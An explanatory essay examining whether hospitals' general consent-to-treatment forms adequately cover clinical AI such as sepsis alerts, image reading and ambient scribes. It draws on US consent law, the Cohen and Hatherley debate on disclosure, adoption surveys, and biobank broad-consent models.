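# Is Blanket Consent Adequate for the Clinical Use of AI?

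## What patients sign, and the kinds of consent

Informed consent is voluntary permission for care or research that a person gives after learning and understanding the relevant facts. Hospitals obtain much of it through a general consent to treatment, a single form that patients sign at registration or admission and that covers routine care without listing each test or tool. Much of that routine care now involves artificial intelligence (AI), and lawyers, ethicists and clinicians disagree about whether the form covers its use.

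Suppose a patient arrives with a suspected chest infection and signs the form at the front desk. On the ward, software combines her vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when the score rises. Another program marks a shadow on her chest X-ray before the radiologist looks at it. At her follow-up visit, an ambient scribe on the doctor's phone listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note. A week later she sends a question through the hospital's online portal, and the answer her doctor approves began as an AI draft. She has signed once and encountered four AI tools, and she may have noticed only the scribe. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that nearly half of US adults do not know whether AI has played any part in their care.

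### What one form covers

Some hospitals have begun to include AI in their general consent forms. South County Health, a Rhode Island hospital system, revised its *General Consent to Treat* in May 2026. The form has thirteen clauses over two pages and applies to all hospital and outpatient services except invasive procedures, surgery and anaesthesia, which require separate consent. The patient authorises examinations, laboratory tests, imaging, medication and vaccination. With the same signature she accepts trainees at the bedside, telemedicine, responsibility for the bill and the hospital's terms for looking after her valuables, and agrees that tissue removed during her care may be used in research.

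Two of the clauses concern AI. In clause 10 the patient acknowledges that the hospital may use "current and future technologies", including AI-assisted diagnostics and robotics, under the supervision of licensed providers, to support diagnosis, treatment and hospital operations. Clause 11, on AI transcription, is far more detailed. An outside vendor supplies the system, the federal health privacy law (HIPAA) governs the information, and only authorised staff and the vendor have access to the transcript. The patient consents to the tool by name and may withdraw at any time without losing her right to care.

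Of the four tools in the example, the scribe has its own clause. The AI read of the X-ray falls under clause 10, and the sepsis alert probably does too, as support for diagnosis. The drafted message fits least well. Clause 7 lets the hospital contact patients through automated systems and prerecorded messages, but that wording suits appointment reminders better than medical advice that software wrote and a doctor approved.

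Other institutions handle consent differently. The medical-consent clause in UC San Diego Health's *Consent Form* lists treatments, X-rays, blood tests, medications and hospital services, but does not mention AI. Hoag, a health system in California, has its telehealth patients acknowledge that generative AI (software that produces new text or images) may help with intake, symptom collection, visit routing, transcription and draft care plans, and that a licensed provider makes all final clinical decisions. Hoag also has a separate form for its scribe, *Consent to AI Scribe Recording* (2025), which gives postal, fax and email contacts for patients who want to withdraw. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Less Typing, More Talking*, patients there give verbal consent before a clinician uses the scribe. These examples are too few to show how common each arrangement is. Three of the four institutions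 single out the scribe, probably because it records the patient's voice, and none of those three asks separately about a sepsis score.

### What makes consent informed

Ethicists usually divide informed consent into four elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation. The clinician discloses the relevant facts, and the patient understands them, decides free of coercion or undue pressure, and authorises the care rather than just going along with it. A signature is evidence of authorisation but very little evidence of the other three elements.

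Clause 10 of the South County form does poorly by this measure. It discloses a category of technology but no particular tool, purpose or error rate. It includes no check that the patient understands, and no way to decline the technology. Clause 1 lets her refuse any specific test or treatment, but she could use that right to refuse the AI read of her X-ray only if she knew about it and the hospital treated the software as separable from the X-ray. Even authorisation is doubtful, because the wording in clause 10 is "I understand", whereas in clause 11 it is "I consent".

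Courts have focused on disclosure, and American law has two tests for how much a doctor must disclose. Under the professional-practice test, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a doctor must tell the patient what a reasonable practitioner would in similar circumstances. A patient who sues normally needs another doctor to testify about what practitioners customarily disclose.

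The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, aged nineteen, had agreed to back surgery without being told of a risk of paralysis that his surgeon later put at about one per cent. After the operation he fell from his hospital bed and lost the use of his legs. The court held that a doctor's duty to disclose depends on what the patient needs to know, not on what doctors customarily tell patients. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to accept the treatment. The court made exceptions for emergencies and cases where disclosure itself would harm the patient, and it required a claimant to show that a reasonable person who knew of the risk would have refused. US states remain divided between this reasonable-patient test and the older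 one.

The two tests can give opposite answers about AI. If few doctors tell patients about the software that reads scans, a doctor who doesn't mention it meets the professional-practice test, even if many patients would have liked to know. Under *Canterbury*, the doctor has to consider whether the software would matter to the patient's decision. A tool that types up the note has little bearing on whether to take an antibiotic, but a program whose reading replaces the radiologist's might matter a good deal to the decision at hand. Both tests also developed around procedures that patients can refuse. Patients aren't offered a choice about the sepsis alert, so it is hard to identify a decision for which information about it would matter.

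### Blanket, broad and other kinds of consent

The terms for consent to uses that are not yet known come mostly from medical research. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* describes the traditional rule that researchers must obtain consent before every study, because consent requires detailed information about the study's methods, purposes and risks. Biobanks store tissue and data for studies that nobody has yet designed, so they could not provide this detail, and many adopted broad consent instead. Several other models followed. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented clinical example of each.

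| Model | What the person agrees to | A possible version for clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket consent | All later uses, with no limits | One signature for any AI the hospital owns or acquires |
| Broad consent | A described range of later uses, with continuing oversight and usually a right to withdraw | One signature for AI that advises clinicians, while a committee vets each new tool |
| Specific consent | One named study, procedure or tool | A separate form for the ambient scribe |
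| Tiered consent | Those categories of use that the person selects in advance | Yes to image reading, no to chatbots |
| Dynamic consent | Uses the person learns of through a digital platform, with choices open to change | A portal message whenever the hospital adds a tool, with a button to decline |
| Meta-consent | A way of being asked (each time, once or never) for each type of use | "Ask me every time about treatment recommendations, never about note-taking" |

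According to *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices*, tiered consent lets a person give broad consent for some categories of research, such as particular diseases, funders or institutions, and withhold it for others. Meta-consent also lets the person choose the consent procedure for each category, for example broad consent to everything at one institution and study-by-study consent for genomics.

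The terms "blanket" and "broad" cause more confusion, because writers use them loosely and sometimes interchangeably. *Dynamic Consent*, a paper on the digital model, discusses the two together as approaches that spare researchers from asking for consent again. *Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes* defines four models but then reports how many Europeans accept "general consent", which is not one of the four and in a hospital means the admission form.

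Even authors who distinguish broad consent from blanket consent draw the line in different places. *'It is an entrustment'* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2017) says that both allow future research "of any kind at any time", but that broad consent also involves appropriate governance. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* likewise makes review by an ethics committee the crucial difference, but its committee also keeps each use within the biobank's scope. Grady and colleagues' definition, which appears in *Informed Consent in the Newly Established Biobank*, requires only that consent to an unspecified range of research come with a few restrictions on content, process or both.

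A hospital form can therefore count as broad consent under one definition but not under another. Clause 10 at South County is much closer to blanket consent than to broad consent. It covers any "future technologies" and mentions no committee that would approve them. Its only restriction is supervision by licensed providers. That is a real limit, but supervising a case is different from the job of an ethics committee, which can decide that a use should not happen at all.

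Two further arrangements are often mistaken for consent. Notice means telling patients that AI is in use without asking their permission. Under an opt-out, the hospital uses the tool unless the patient objects, so a patient who has never heard of the tool counts as willing. Hospitals may also use risk-sorted disclosure, in which they decide which AI uses require consent, notice or neither. The result can resemble tiered consent on paper, but in tiered consent the patient sorts the uses. Clause 10, which uses the words "I understand", is arguably a notice that patients sign.

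### Permission for data and permission for care

A patient's permission to use her records to build AI does not cover the use of that AI in her care. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* (Mihut, Cristache and colleagues, 2026) reviewed thirty sources, which consistently stressed keeping consent to clinical care separate from consent to research. According to its introduction, a patient who lets researchers train a model on her scans has not thereby agreed to a diagnosis with that model's help, and may not know that anyone would attempt one. Most of the sources were conceptual or regulatory, so the review is better evidence of how scholars frame the problem than of what patients experience.

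Permission to use a patient's records is separate from permission to use AI in her care. She can keep her records out of a training set and still receive a sepsis score on her next admission, or donate all her records and still object to the AI scribe. In *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out*, Rosenblat (2026) recounts an attempt to stop the sharing of health data through a patient portal, which involved a notary, employees who gave wrong information and a hospital that did not honour its own policies. The account is a warning about opt-outs in general, but the dispute was over where records could be sent, and winning it would not by itself have kept AI out of Rosenblat's treatment.

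Consent to an ambient scribe is hard to classify because the recording serves the patient's care and is also valuable data. Clause 11 of the South County form restricts the transcript to the care team and the vendor, but does not cover whether the vendor may use it to improve its own software.

### What the AI does, and how common it is

How much a patient has at stake depends on what the tool does and who checks its output. A background alert, such as the sepsis score, runs on every patient in a ward, but clinicians see it only when it fires. Decision-support software, such as the AI that reads X-rays, advises a clinician, who makes the decision. In both cases the clinician's judgement protects the patient, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that protection.

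An ambient scribe writes the medical record but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. In KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*, the family physician Eric Boose says he can face his patients and listen instead of typing. The risk is that he will miss an error in the note, and Cleveland Clinic, where he works, requires physicians to approve the text before it enters the record. AI-drafted portal messages depend on the same kind of check. A chatbot that answers patients directly may have no such check.

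With autonomous clinical AI, a diagnosis or prescription takes effect before any clinician has reviewed the case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an early example, IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. Consent wording that promises supervision by licensed providers, or final decisions by a clinician, does not describe such a tool.

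The best figures for hospitals come from a national survey by the American Hospital Association. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals from 2025. It found that 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI, and 69% used predictive AI, which calculates the likelihood of events such as sepsis or readmission. In early 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked physicians about seventeen uses of AI for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

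| Role | Share of hospitals, 2025, from Richwine and colleagues | Share of physicians, 2026, from the AMA |
|---|---|---|
| Background alert | 70% (predicting inpatient risks) | No figure for current use |
| Decision support | 55% (image reading); 54% (clinical decision support) | 17% (assistive diagnosis) |
| Ambient scribe | 73% | 28% (billing codes, charts or visit notes) |
| Drafted portal messages | 42% | 19% |
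| Patient-facing chatbot | 32% | No figure for current use |
| Autonomous AI | Not a category in the survey | No figure for current use |

The columns differ so much partly because a hospital counts as a user if it has the tool anywhere, while each physician answered for their own practice. Neither the 70% nor any other figure in these columns is the share of patients whose care involves AI.

Hospitals with at least one use of AI had, on average, about nine of the sixteen uses on the survey's list. Some of these are administrative, such as scheduling and billing, but a hospital that wanted specific consent for every clinical use would still need several forms. Much of the practical appeal of blanket consent is that it requires only one signature.

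Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown fast, but less than a comparison of 31.5% in 2024 with 77% in 2025 suggests. The 2024 figure, from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), covers only tools built into the electronic record, and the matching figure for 2025 is 61%. Reported use of predictive AI within the electronic record fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The 2024 figure comes from a federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The fall probably doesn't mean that hospitals stopped using predictive AI, because Chang and colleagues left "don't know" answers out of their calculation, whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them with the non-users.

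Whether patients encounter predictive AI depends greatly on where they go for care. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, according to Chang and colleagues.

The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, says 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, but only 72% reported at least one use in the survey itself. The AMA reached 81% by adding the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered, and labeled the total "any awareness or use". The 2023 questionnaire had no such option, so it is fairer to compare 38% with 72%, though this is still inexact because the AMA lengthened its list of uses between the surveys. A later survey by Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors and offers them free AI tools, found that more than half of physicians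 were using AI daily, as Vaidya reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026).

The 9% who were unsure also matter for consent, because a doctor who does not know which tools the practice runs cannot tell a patient about them. There is also little sign that physicians want disclosure to be mandatory. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear liability rules came first, and new requirements on patient consent and on disclosure to patients came last. The question was about doctors' own trust, not what patients deserve to hear. Still, the ranking gives little reason to expect a custom of disclosure to develop unprompted, and in states that follow the professional-practice test, custom sets the legal duty.

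## The view that consent to treatment already covers AI

The simplest answer is that hospitals need no AI clause in their consent forms. A patient who accepts an antibiotic has consented to it, whether her doctor chose it with the help of software, a textbook or a colleague. If that is right, the UC San Diego form, which does not mention AI, is adequate as long as a clinician makes the decision.

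### The legal argument

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen works out what this view would mean in American law. He imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor advises surgery instead of monitoring the tumour. She explains the operation, its benefits and the risks of erectile dysfunction and incontinence, but does not tell him that her advice rests on a machine-learning system (software that learns patterns from past cases), which analysed his age, tumour size and other details in his records. Cohen concludes that courts would generally not hold her liable for the omission.

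The conclusion depends on comparing AI software with the other sources of a doctor's advice, such as "vague memories from a medical school lecture", what colleagues did during training, recent journal articles and how the last thirty patients fared. Doctors don't recite these sources, and most patients would find it odd if they did. If the software is the same kind of source, the doctor need not mention it either.

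Cohen finds little in either legal test for disclosure to suggest that doctors must tell patients about AI. The professional-practice test depends on what doctors customarily disclose, but AI was too new in 2020 for any such custom to exist, and Cohen's impression was that few doctors told patients about older computerised decision aids. Under the reasonable-patient test, most courts have confined the duty to the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and the risks and benefits of each, which leaves out how the doctor arrived at the recommendation. Some states also require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so a doctor there who prescribes a drug on software's advice has no duty to obtain it.

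In *Sinclair v. Block* (1993), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a doctor needed no special consent to use forceps during a delivery, because forceps were a tool for carrying out the treatment the patient had agreed to on admission. Cohen cites the case in a footnote on "bundling", the idea that consent to treatment includes consent to its minor components, but leaves open where AI fits. To hold that general consent covers AI is in effect to treat AI as the same kind of tool as forceps.

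Cohen argues that a doctor can rely on software without being able to explain it if the doctor has good reason to believe it works, which Cohen calls an "epistemic warrant". This is a reply to the objection that a doctor can follow a journal article but often can't explain how a machine-learning system reached its answer. Doctors can prescribe aspirin without explaining its mechanism because they have good reason to believe it works. Few of them know the details of the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and they rely on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to have checked. Cohen contrasts this with a doctor who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. Any patient would want to know about that, because the doctor has no reason to believe the toy works.

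People outside law schools also naturally compare AI with ordinary tools. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons would next need permission for each type of suture. A patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of the doctor's software, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." But another patient in that study wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Patients can find the argument natural, but these remarks don't establish how many accept it.

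Cohen also doubts that disclosing everything would help patients much. Long lists make it harder to pick out the risks that matter, and mentioning AI could put people off sound advice. The simplest disclosure would be a vague line telling patients that the doctor consulted many inputs, including machine learning, which Cohen dismisses as an empty ritual. Clause 10 of the South County form, with its "current and future technologies", is similar. The argument therefore offers blanket AI clauses less support than it first appears, because such a clause is unnecessary if AI is an ordinary tool and too vague to help if AI is something more.

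### When a doctor would have to speak

Cohen allows several exceptions but has little confidence that courts would accept them. The clearest is when a doctor relied on AI and denies it when the patient asks. This exception protects only patients who think to ask, and Cohen expects that few will.

A stronger duty might arise where the software's output effectively determines the doctor's decision. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient had requested a particular urologist, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated without the patient's knowledge. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. Cohen extends the idea to a patient who consults a renowned diagnostician and unknowingly gets a junior colleague's diagnosis. The more automatically a doctor adopts the software's recommendation, the more closely the software resembles that colleague.

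Another exception covers tools that serve interests other than the patient's. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Moore v. Regents* (1990) that a doctor must disclose personal research or financial interests that may affect medical judgement. By analogy, a hospital might have to disclose software adopted to steer patients towards cheaper but slightly less effective treatment.

The last exception applies when a doctor has no good reason to trust the tool. It follows from the aspirin comparison, and it may be the largest of the four because it depends on how well hospitals test what they install. In discussing what the law should be, Cohen finds the case for disclosure strongest in this situation and when a doctor is not free to disregard the software, perhaps because of hospital policy or because an insurer will pay only for the treatment the software recommends.

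Later legal commentary has kept Cohen's default but put more weight on the exceptions. *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (Cohen and Slottje, 2024) describes the law as uncertain and looks to shared decision-making for a solution. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. She nevertheless recommends "proportionate transparency", meaning that doctors should explain more when the AI has more influence on treatment.

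### The ethical argument

A doctor can stay within the law and still wrong a patient, and most ethicists who have written about undisclosed AI think that she does. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley has defended both sides. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, a doctoral thesis, argued that clinicians must disclose AI that recommends treatment, and that Cohen had underestimated the legal case too. The thesis suggested, for example, that existing precedents support disclosure by doctors who have a financial stake in the tool's developer or little experience of using it. (Cohen had already noted that most courts refuse to make doctors disclose their inexperience.)

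A year later, Hatherley (2024) rejected the duty to disclose altogether in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The paper addresses only whether it is morally objectionable for a clinician to stay silent, and leaves open whether telling patients would be wiser or better. It disputes three arguments for disclosure, as well as a claimed right to refuse AI, which Hatherley considers far too broad.

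Patients are entitled to decide whether to accept serious risks, and medical AI may carry several. An attacker could subtly alter a scan so that the software misreads it and nobody notices. A tool may perform worse in a new hospital than it did in testing, or worse for some ethnic groups than for others.

Hatherley considers the first danger exaggerated. The most likely motive for such an attack is insurance fraud, simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, and nobody expects doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which has already harmed some patients. The second danger is real, but a hospital should deal with it by testing the tool silently (running it without acting on its output), auditing and monitoring it, or by not using it. Asking the patient to accept the risk makes her responsible for a problem that the hospital, the regulator and the developer should have fixed.

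Hatherley argues that it is a double standard to require doctors to warn patients about bias in AI. Doctors have implicit biases about race, gender and class that affect the care they give, yet nobody requires them to warn patients about those. Critics answer that bias in software is harder to detect, because the software's reasoning is opaque and people grow complacent about machines. They add that training, colleagues and the threat of lawsuits restrain human bias. Hatherley replies that experts often distrust algorithms and prefer their own judgement, and that developers fear lawsuits too.

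Hatherley's point about distrust at best balances the opposing argument, since people can be too trusting of one tool and too suspicious of another. The point about lawsuits is weaker, because a patient who never learns that software influenced her care is unlikely to sue over it. Hatherley's example is the maker of COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes, but critics of COMPAS knew that it was in use.

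Jessica Findley and colleagues argued in 2020 that information is material if it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their decisions, and that the use of AI probably would. Hatherley begins with Cohen's comparison to lectures and journals, then argues that the number of patients who would react to a fact cannot by itself create a duty to disclose it. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment on learning that their doctor was gay, but that would not oblige gay doctors to disclose their sexuality.

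This defeats the counting test, but some patients want to know about AI for reasons other than prejudice. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants rated it important or very important to hear about every use of AI in their care. In focus groups, some wanted to hear about AI in diagnosis, surgery and monitoring but were content not to hear about it in appointment scheduling. One wanted to know about AI in device monitoring so they would know whom to contact if something went wrong. The homophobia example involves no such practical reason.

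Hatherley adds that studies had shown that people are averse to algorithms, but not that they are averse to doctors who use them. Researchers have begun to fill this gap in the evidence, for instance with the experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. Hatherley also argues that rejecting a more accurate tool is irrational, so a reasonable patient would not do it. This holds only if the tool is more accurate for the patient in question.

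**Autonomy.** Software can have value judgements built into it. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how long they were likely to extend life, although some patients care more about quality of life. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under tight control but raise the risk of dangerous lows. A patient who doesn't know about the software may not realise that someone else's priorities have influenced the advice.

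Hatherley answers that a textbook recommending tight control reflects the same value judgement, and doctors don't have to disclose that they relied on the textbook. The doctor and patient can still discuss what the patient wants. If a doctor can't explain an answer from opaque software, disclosing that she used the software won't help her explain it.

This answer holds only if the clinician knows what values the software contains. The 2023 thesis used the same two products to argue that clinicians should tell patients about those values. The two positions are closer than they look, because under both of them the cancer patient should hear that the treatment offering the longest life may not offer the best life. The patient needs to hear about this trade-off more than the name of the tool, and a doctor who knows what Watson was maximising can explain it without mentioning Watson. If she doesn't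 know, telling the patient that she used Watson would not help much.

Hatherley's final argument is that a duty to disclose could do harm, because hospitals and developers might use disclosure to deflect blame by saying that the patient was told and went ahead. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) raise the same worry in the title of their editorial, *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. The worry is plausible, especially when disclosure amounts to a signature on an admission form, but Hatherley gives no example of an institution escaping responsibility in this way. It is also a better argument against treating disclosure as a waiver than against disclosure itself, since a hospital can owe its patients both a well-tested tool and an honest account of it.

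### Which tools the argument covers

Hatherley's paper is explicitly about decision support and covers only "locked" models, which do not change after approval. Decision support still includes a good deal of hospital AI, such as the X-ray program from the first example and the sepsis alert, provided that a nurse or doctor decides what to do about the alert.

Comparing AI with a textbook does not work for other common tools. An ambient scribe does not recommend treatment, and patients may object to it because it records them. With a chatbot that answers patients directly, or an autonomous system such as IDx-DR, no clinician reviews the software's output before it reaches the patient.

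The second limit has held up less well. Hatherley took only locked models to be eligible for FDA approval, citing a 2018 FDA document. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so the manufacturer can update the model within set limits without a new application. Vendors of generative tools also replace the underlying language models as better ones appear. These changes matter for the textbook comparison because a journal article stays the same after a doctor reads it. A doctor's reasons for trusting last year's version of a tool may not apply to this year's, so someone has to check whether they still do.

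### Whether standard practice implies consent

Some defenders of general consent go further and claim that patients implicitly agree to AI once it is standard practice. Donahue objects in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* that a practice can become standard without serving patients well. Donahue cites a study in which about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and fewer than half of those checked them for bias. The hospitals unable to check were often under-resourced, so the risk fell disproportionately on poor and rural communities. Donahue argues that patients cannot be presumed to have accepted that risk.

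The argument from standard practice fails as a claim about what patients have accepted, because a person's silence about something she has never heard of is no evidence that she agrees to it, however common the practice is. A patient who rolls up her sleeve for an injection consents without a word because she can see what is about to happen. But Mukherjee reported that many US adults can't say whether AI has played any part in their care.

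The forceps case suggests a better defence, which doesn't depend on what patients know. A woman who agrees to a delivery delegates the choice of instruments to her doctor, whether or not she has heard of forceps. In the same way, a patient can agree to a diagnosis and let the doctor decide which software, if any, to consult. Almost all medical care involves this kind of delegation, which Donahue's objection to implied consent doesn't rule out.

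Bias partly undermines the argument that the patient delegates the choice to her doctor. She trusts the doctor to have good grounds for it, but a doctor whose hospital has never tested its software on different groups may have no such grounds for some patients. Cohen gives the example of a breast cancer tool developed with too little data from African-American women, whose breast density tends to differ from that of white women. If the tool is still better than the alternative, Cohen suggests, there may be a role for consent, as there is when a patient tries a drug that researchers tested on a different cancer. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, goes further and calls it a form of racial injustice if law and ethics do not require telling people of colour about technology that probably encodes past inequities in care.

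Hatherley's appeal to a double standard does not adequately answer this. A hospital can measure a tool's error rate for each group of patients, whereas no doctor can tell a patient how far unconscious bias will affect an appointment. Once the hospital has found a large gap between groups, or has decided not to look for one, it has specific information that bears on a particular patient's care. Hatherley would say that the hospital should fix the tool or stop using it. That is right, but until the hospital does so, the patient has a good claim to that information.

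### When software replaces the doctor's judgement

The textbook comparison has another weakness. A doctor has to work out how a textbook's general knowledge applies to a particular patient, but AI can produce an answer for that patient, which the doctor can adopt without that reasoning.

A colleague's opinion is therefore a closer comparison, but Cohen is less sure about that case. Cohen describes a young doctor who phones a senior mentor about a difficult diagnosis, accepts the mentor's answer without understanding it and presents it to the patient without mentioning the call. The doctor has good reason to trust the mentor and is acting in the patient's interest, but Cohen can't decide whether the silence betrays the patient's trust. Many uses of decision support are probably more like that call than like drawing on a half-remembered lecture.

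Hatherley responds that if software plays too large a role, the wrong lies in that role, not in failing to tell the patient about it. This is persuasive when a hurried doctor misuses a tool designed to assist her. It does not work for IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised to work alone. Nobody is misusing IDx-DR, so misuse cannot be the wrong. The argument that general consent covers AI depends on a clinician making the decision, which does not happen with IDx-DR.

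Whether consent to treatment covers decision support varies from one hospital to another, and the wording of the consent form can't settle it. A radiologist who reads the scan herself and disagrees with the software when she has reason to is using it much as she would use a journal. One who must justify every disagreement to a committee, or who has forty more scans to read before lunch, may have only nominal control over the decision. How often clinicians overrule a tool is a poor guide to their control, since a low rate could mean either that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A hospital that relies on the comparison with a textbook would do better to find out how often its clinicians catch the tool's mistakes.

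## The view that broad consent works if oversight backs it

On this view, one signature is enough if it covers a described range of AI uses and if someone examines each tool before it reaches patients, with the power to reject it. A committee could find out how often a hospital's radiologists catch a tool's mistakes, which a patient has no way to do, and could refuse to install the tool if it performs badly. The model comes from biobanks, where ethicists have argued over it since the 1990s.

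### Why biobanks stopped asking each time

Biobanks stopped asking donors to consent to each study because they collect samples for research that nobody has yet planned. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) note in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* that a biobank keeps samples for years or decades and may supply dozens or even hundreds of new projects a year. A donor who gives blood in 2026 may therefore contribute to a study that a scientist first thinks of in 2035.

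Asking the biobank's donors for consent again in 2035 would be expensive. Staff would have to trace people who have moved, and the money would come out of the research budget. The donors who reply may also differ from those who don't, which would bias the results. In a dementia biobank, many donors will by then have lost the capacity to decide, so a relative or other surrogate would have to decide for them. Frequent requests also produce "consent fatigue", in which people drop out or agree out of habit without reading.

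These reasons explain why biobanks changed their practice, but a cheaper procedure is not automatically a valid form of consent, so defenders of broad consent had to argue separately for its validity.

### Consent to a system of governance

The ethicist Mark Sheehan stated this view's conclusion in the title of a 2011 paper, *Broad consent is informed consent*. The donor agrees to an arrangement under which other people will choose the studies, rather than to each study, and she can know a good deal about that arrangement when she signs. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* (Beskow 2016) calls this "consent to governance". *In Defense of Broad Consent* (Helgesson 2011) starts from the common view that consent procedures are a means of respecting people's autonomy and integrity, which leaves open whether a different kind of research might need a different procedure.

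Mikkelsen and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent should tell people about the risks and benefits that matter and let them accept or refuse in line with their own values.
2. Once the biobank has the sample, the physical risk is very small. The main dangers are that personal information will leak and that researchers will use the sample for something the donor objects to.
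3. How likely these are depends much more on the biobank's rules, security and competence than on the details of any one study.
4. The biobank can describe its rules, security and oversight on the day the donor joins.
5. A donor who understands and accepts that description therefore has the information she needs, and a single consent can be valid.

If the main danger to donors is a hacker getting into the database, study-by-study consent would tell them a lot about each project but very little about that danger, since a breach exposes everyone in the database, whichever studies used their samples. Asking only once also lets the biobank spend more staff time on a face-to-face conversation, which some evidence suggests improves understanding.

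The argument does not support blanket consent, because a donor who gives it has no system of governance to evaluate. The bioethicist David Wendler set out a supervised alternative in *One-time general consent for research on biological samples* (2006). Researchers tell donors about any risks, the lack of direct benefit and what information they will receive later, and invite questions. Donors also rely on an ethics committee, which may approve only ethical research that poses no more than minimal risk, so those who agree to unknown studies at least know that none should be dangerous.

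### The conditions

Mikkelsen and colleagues think ordinary broad consent doesn't protect donors' values or keep their consent meaningful over the years. They accept broad consent only if it is also "deep", which requires four things.

The consent form has to state a scope, including the values that will guide the choice of research and any areas the biobank rules out. European data protection authorities similarly accept broad consent to the use of health data for projects within a defined area, with additional safeguards, but they do not accept consent that covers all future research.

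Ethics reviewers then have to decide whether each new study falls within that scope. Mikkelsen and colleagues want reviewers to judge this separately from whether the study is safe and well designed, and to consider minority views, since a project that most donors welcome may offend some of them. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* argues that a biobank needs an independent review board under any model of consent, because research rarely divides neatly into separate projects and someone must judge when a project is different enough to need new permission.

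The biobank also has to keep donors informed, perhaps once a year, about finished studies, newly approved ones and future plans. Under the consent form, a biobank that stopped sending these reports would lose its permission. The reports support the last condition, a right to withdraw, which is of little use to people who have forgotten they are in a biobank.

Mikkelsen and colleagues admit that a strict scope will block some research that donors would have approved if asked, and that reviewers will sometimes misjudge what donors would accept. They think regular reports would tire people less than repeated consent forms, because donors can ignore a newsletter but have to make a decision when given a consent form. This is fair, but it also means that a biobank can meet the reporting condition with newsletters that nobody reads.

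Oversight is probably also the most important of the four conditions to the public. Beskow points out that surveys of opinion on broad consent describe it to respondents as leaving decisions to an ethics board or similar body, so the support they find is only for supervised use.

### The American rule

Since 2019, researchers in the United States have been able to seek broad consent to reuse identifiable samples or records under the Common Rule, a set of regulations on research with human subjects that many federal agencies have adopted. They could already seek consent to the particular study or ask an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that oversees research ethics, to waive consent.

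Maloy and Bass (2020), in *Understanding Broad Consent*, set out what a broad consent form must contain. It must describe the types of research well enough for a reasonable person to decide that she would agree to them. It must also list the information or samples involved, the kinds of institution that may use them and the period of use, which can be indefinite. If the donor will not hear about individual studies, the form must tell her so and add that she might have refused some of them. She can stop taking part at any time without penalty.

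Beskow had criticised the draft rule for removing IRB review of later studies, but the final version kept a limited review. HHS, the US health department, describes two exemptions from the full regulations, one for storing material and one for studies that use it. A study is exempt only if the IRB finds that it is within the scope of the consent. The rule requires a scope, a review and a right to withdraw, but it lets institutions leave donors uninformed about later studies if they warn donors of this first. This is broad consent, but it lacks the depth that Mikkelsen and colleagues require.

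Under the rule, if a person declines broad consent, no IRB can later waive consent for the use of her identifiable material. Maloy and Bass give the example of a woman who wants an assurance that her tissue will not be used in certain kinds of research. When the investigator mentions one of these kinds, she declines to sign, and the investigator cannot use her tissue.

An institution that offers broad consent must therefore track who refused and what everyone else agreed to. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* page gives the need for a sophisticated tracking system as one reason its IRB has no plans to implement the option. Another is that researchers have easier routes. SACHRP (2017), the government's advisory committee on research protections, noted that the option gives people some control but does not substantially change researchers' ability to use samples without names attached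 or to get a waiver. Asking for broad consent risks a binding refusal, which an institution can avoid by using those other routes instead.

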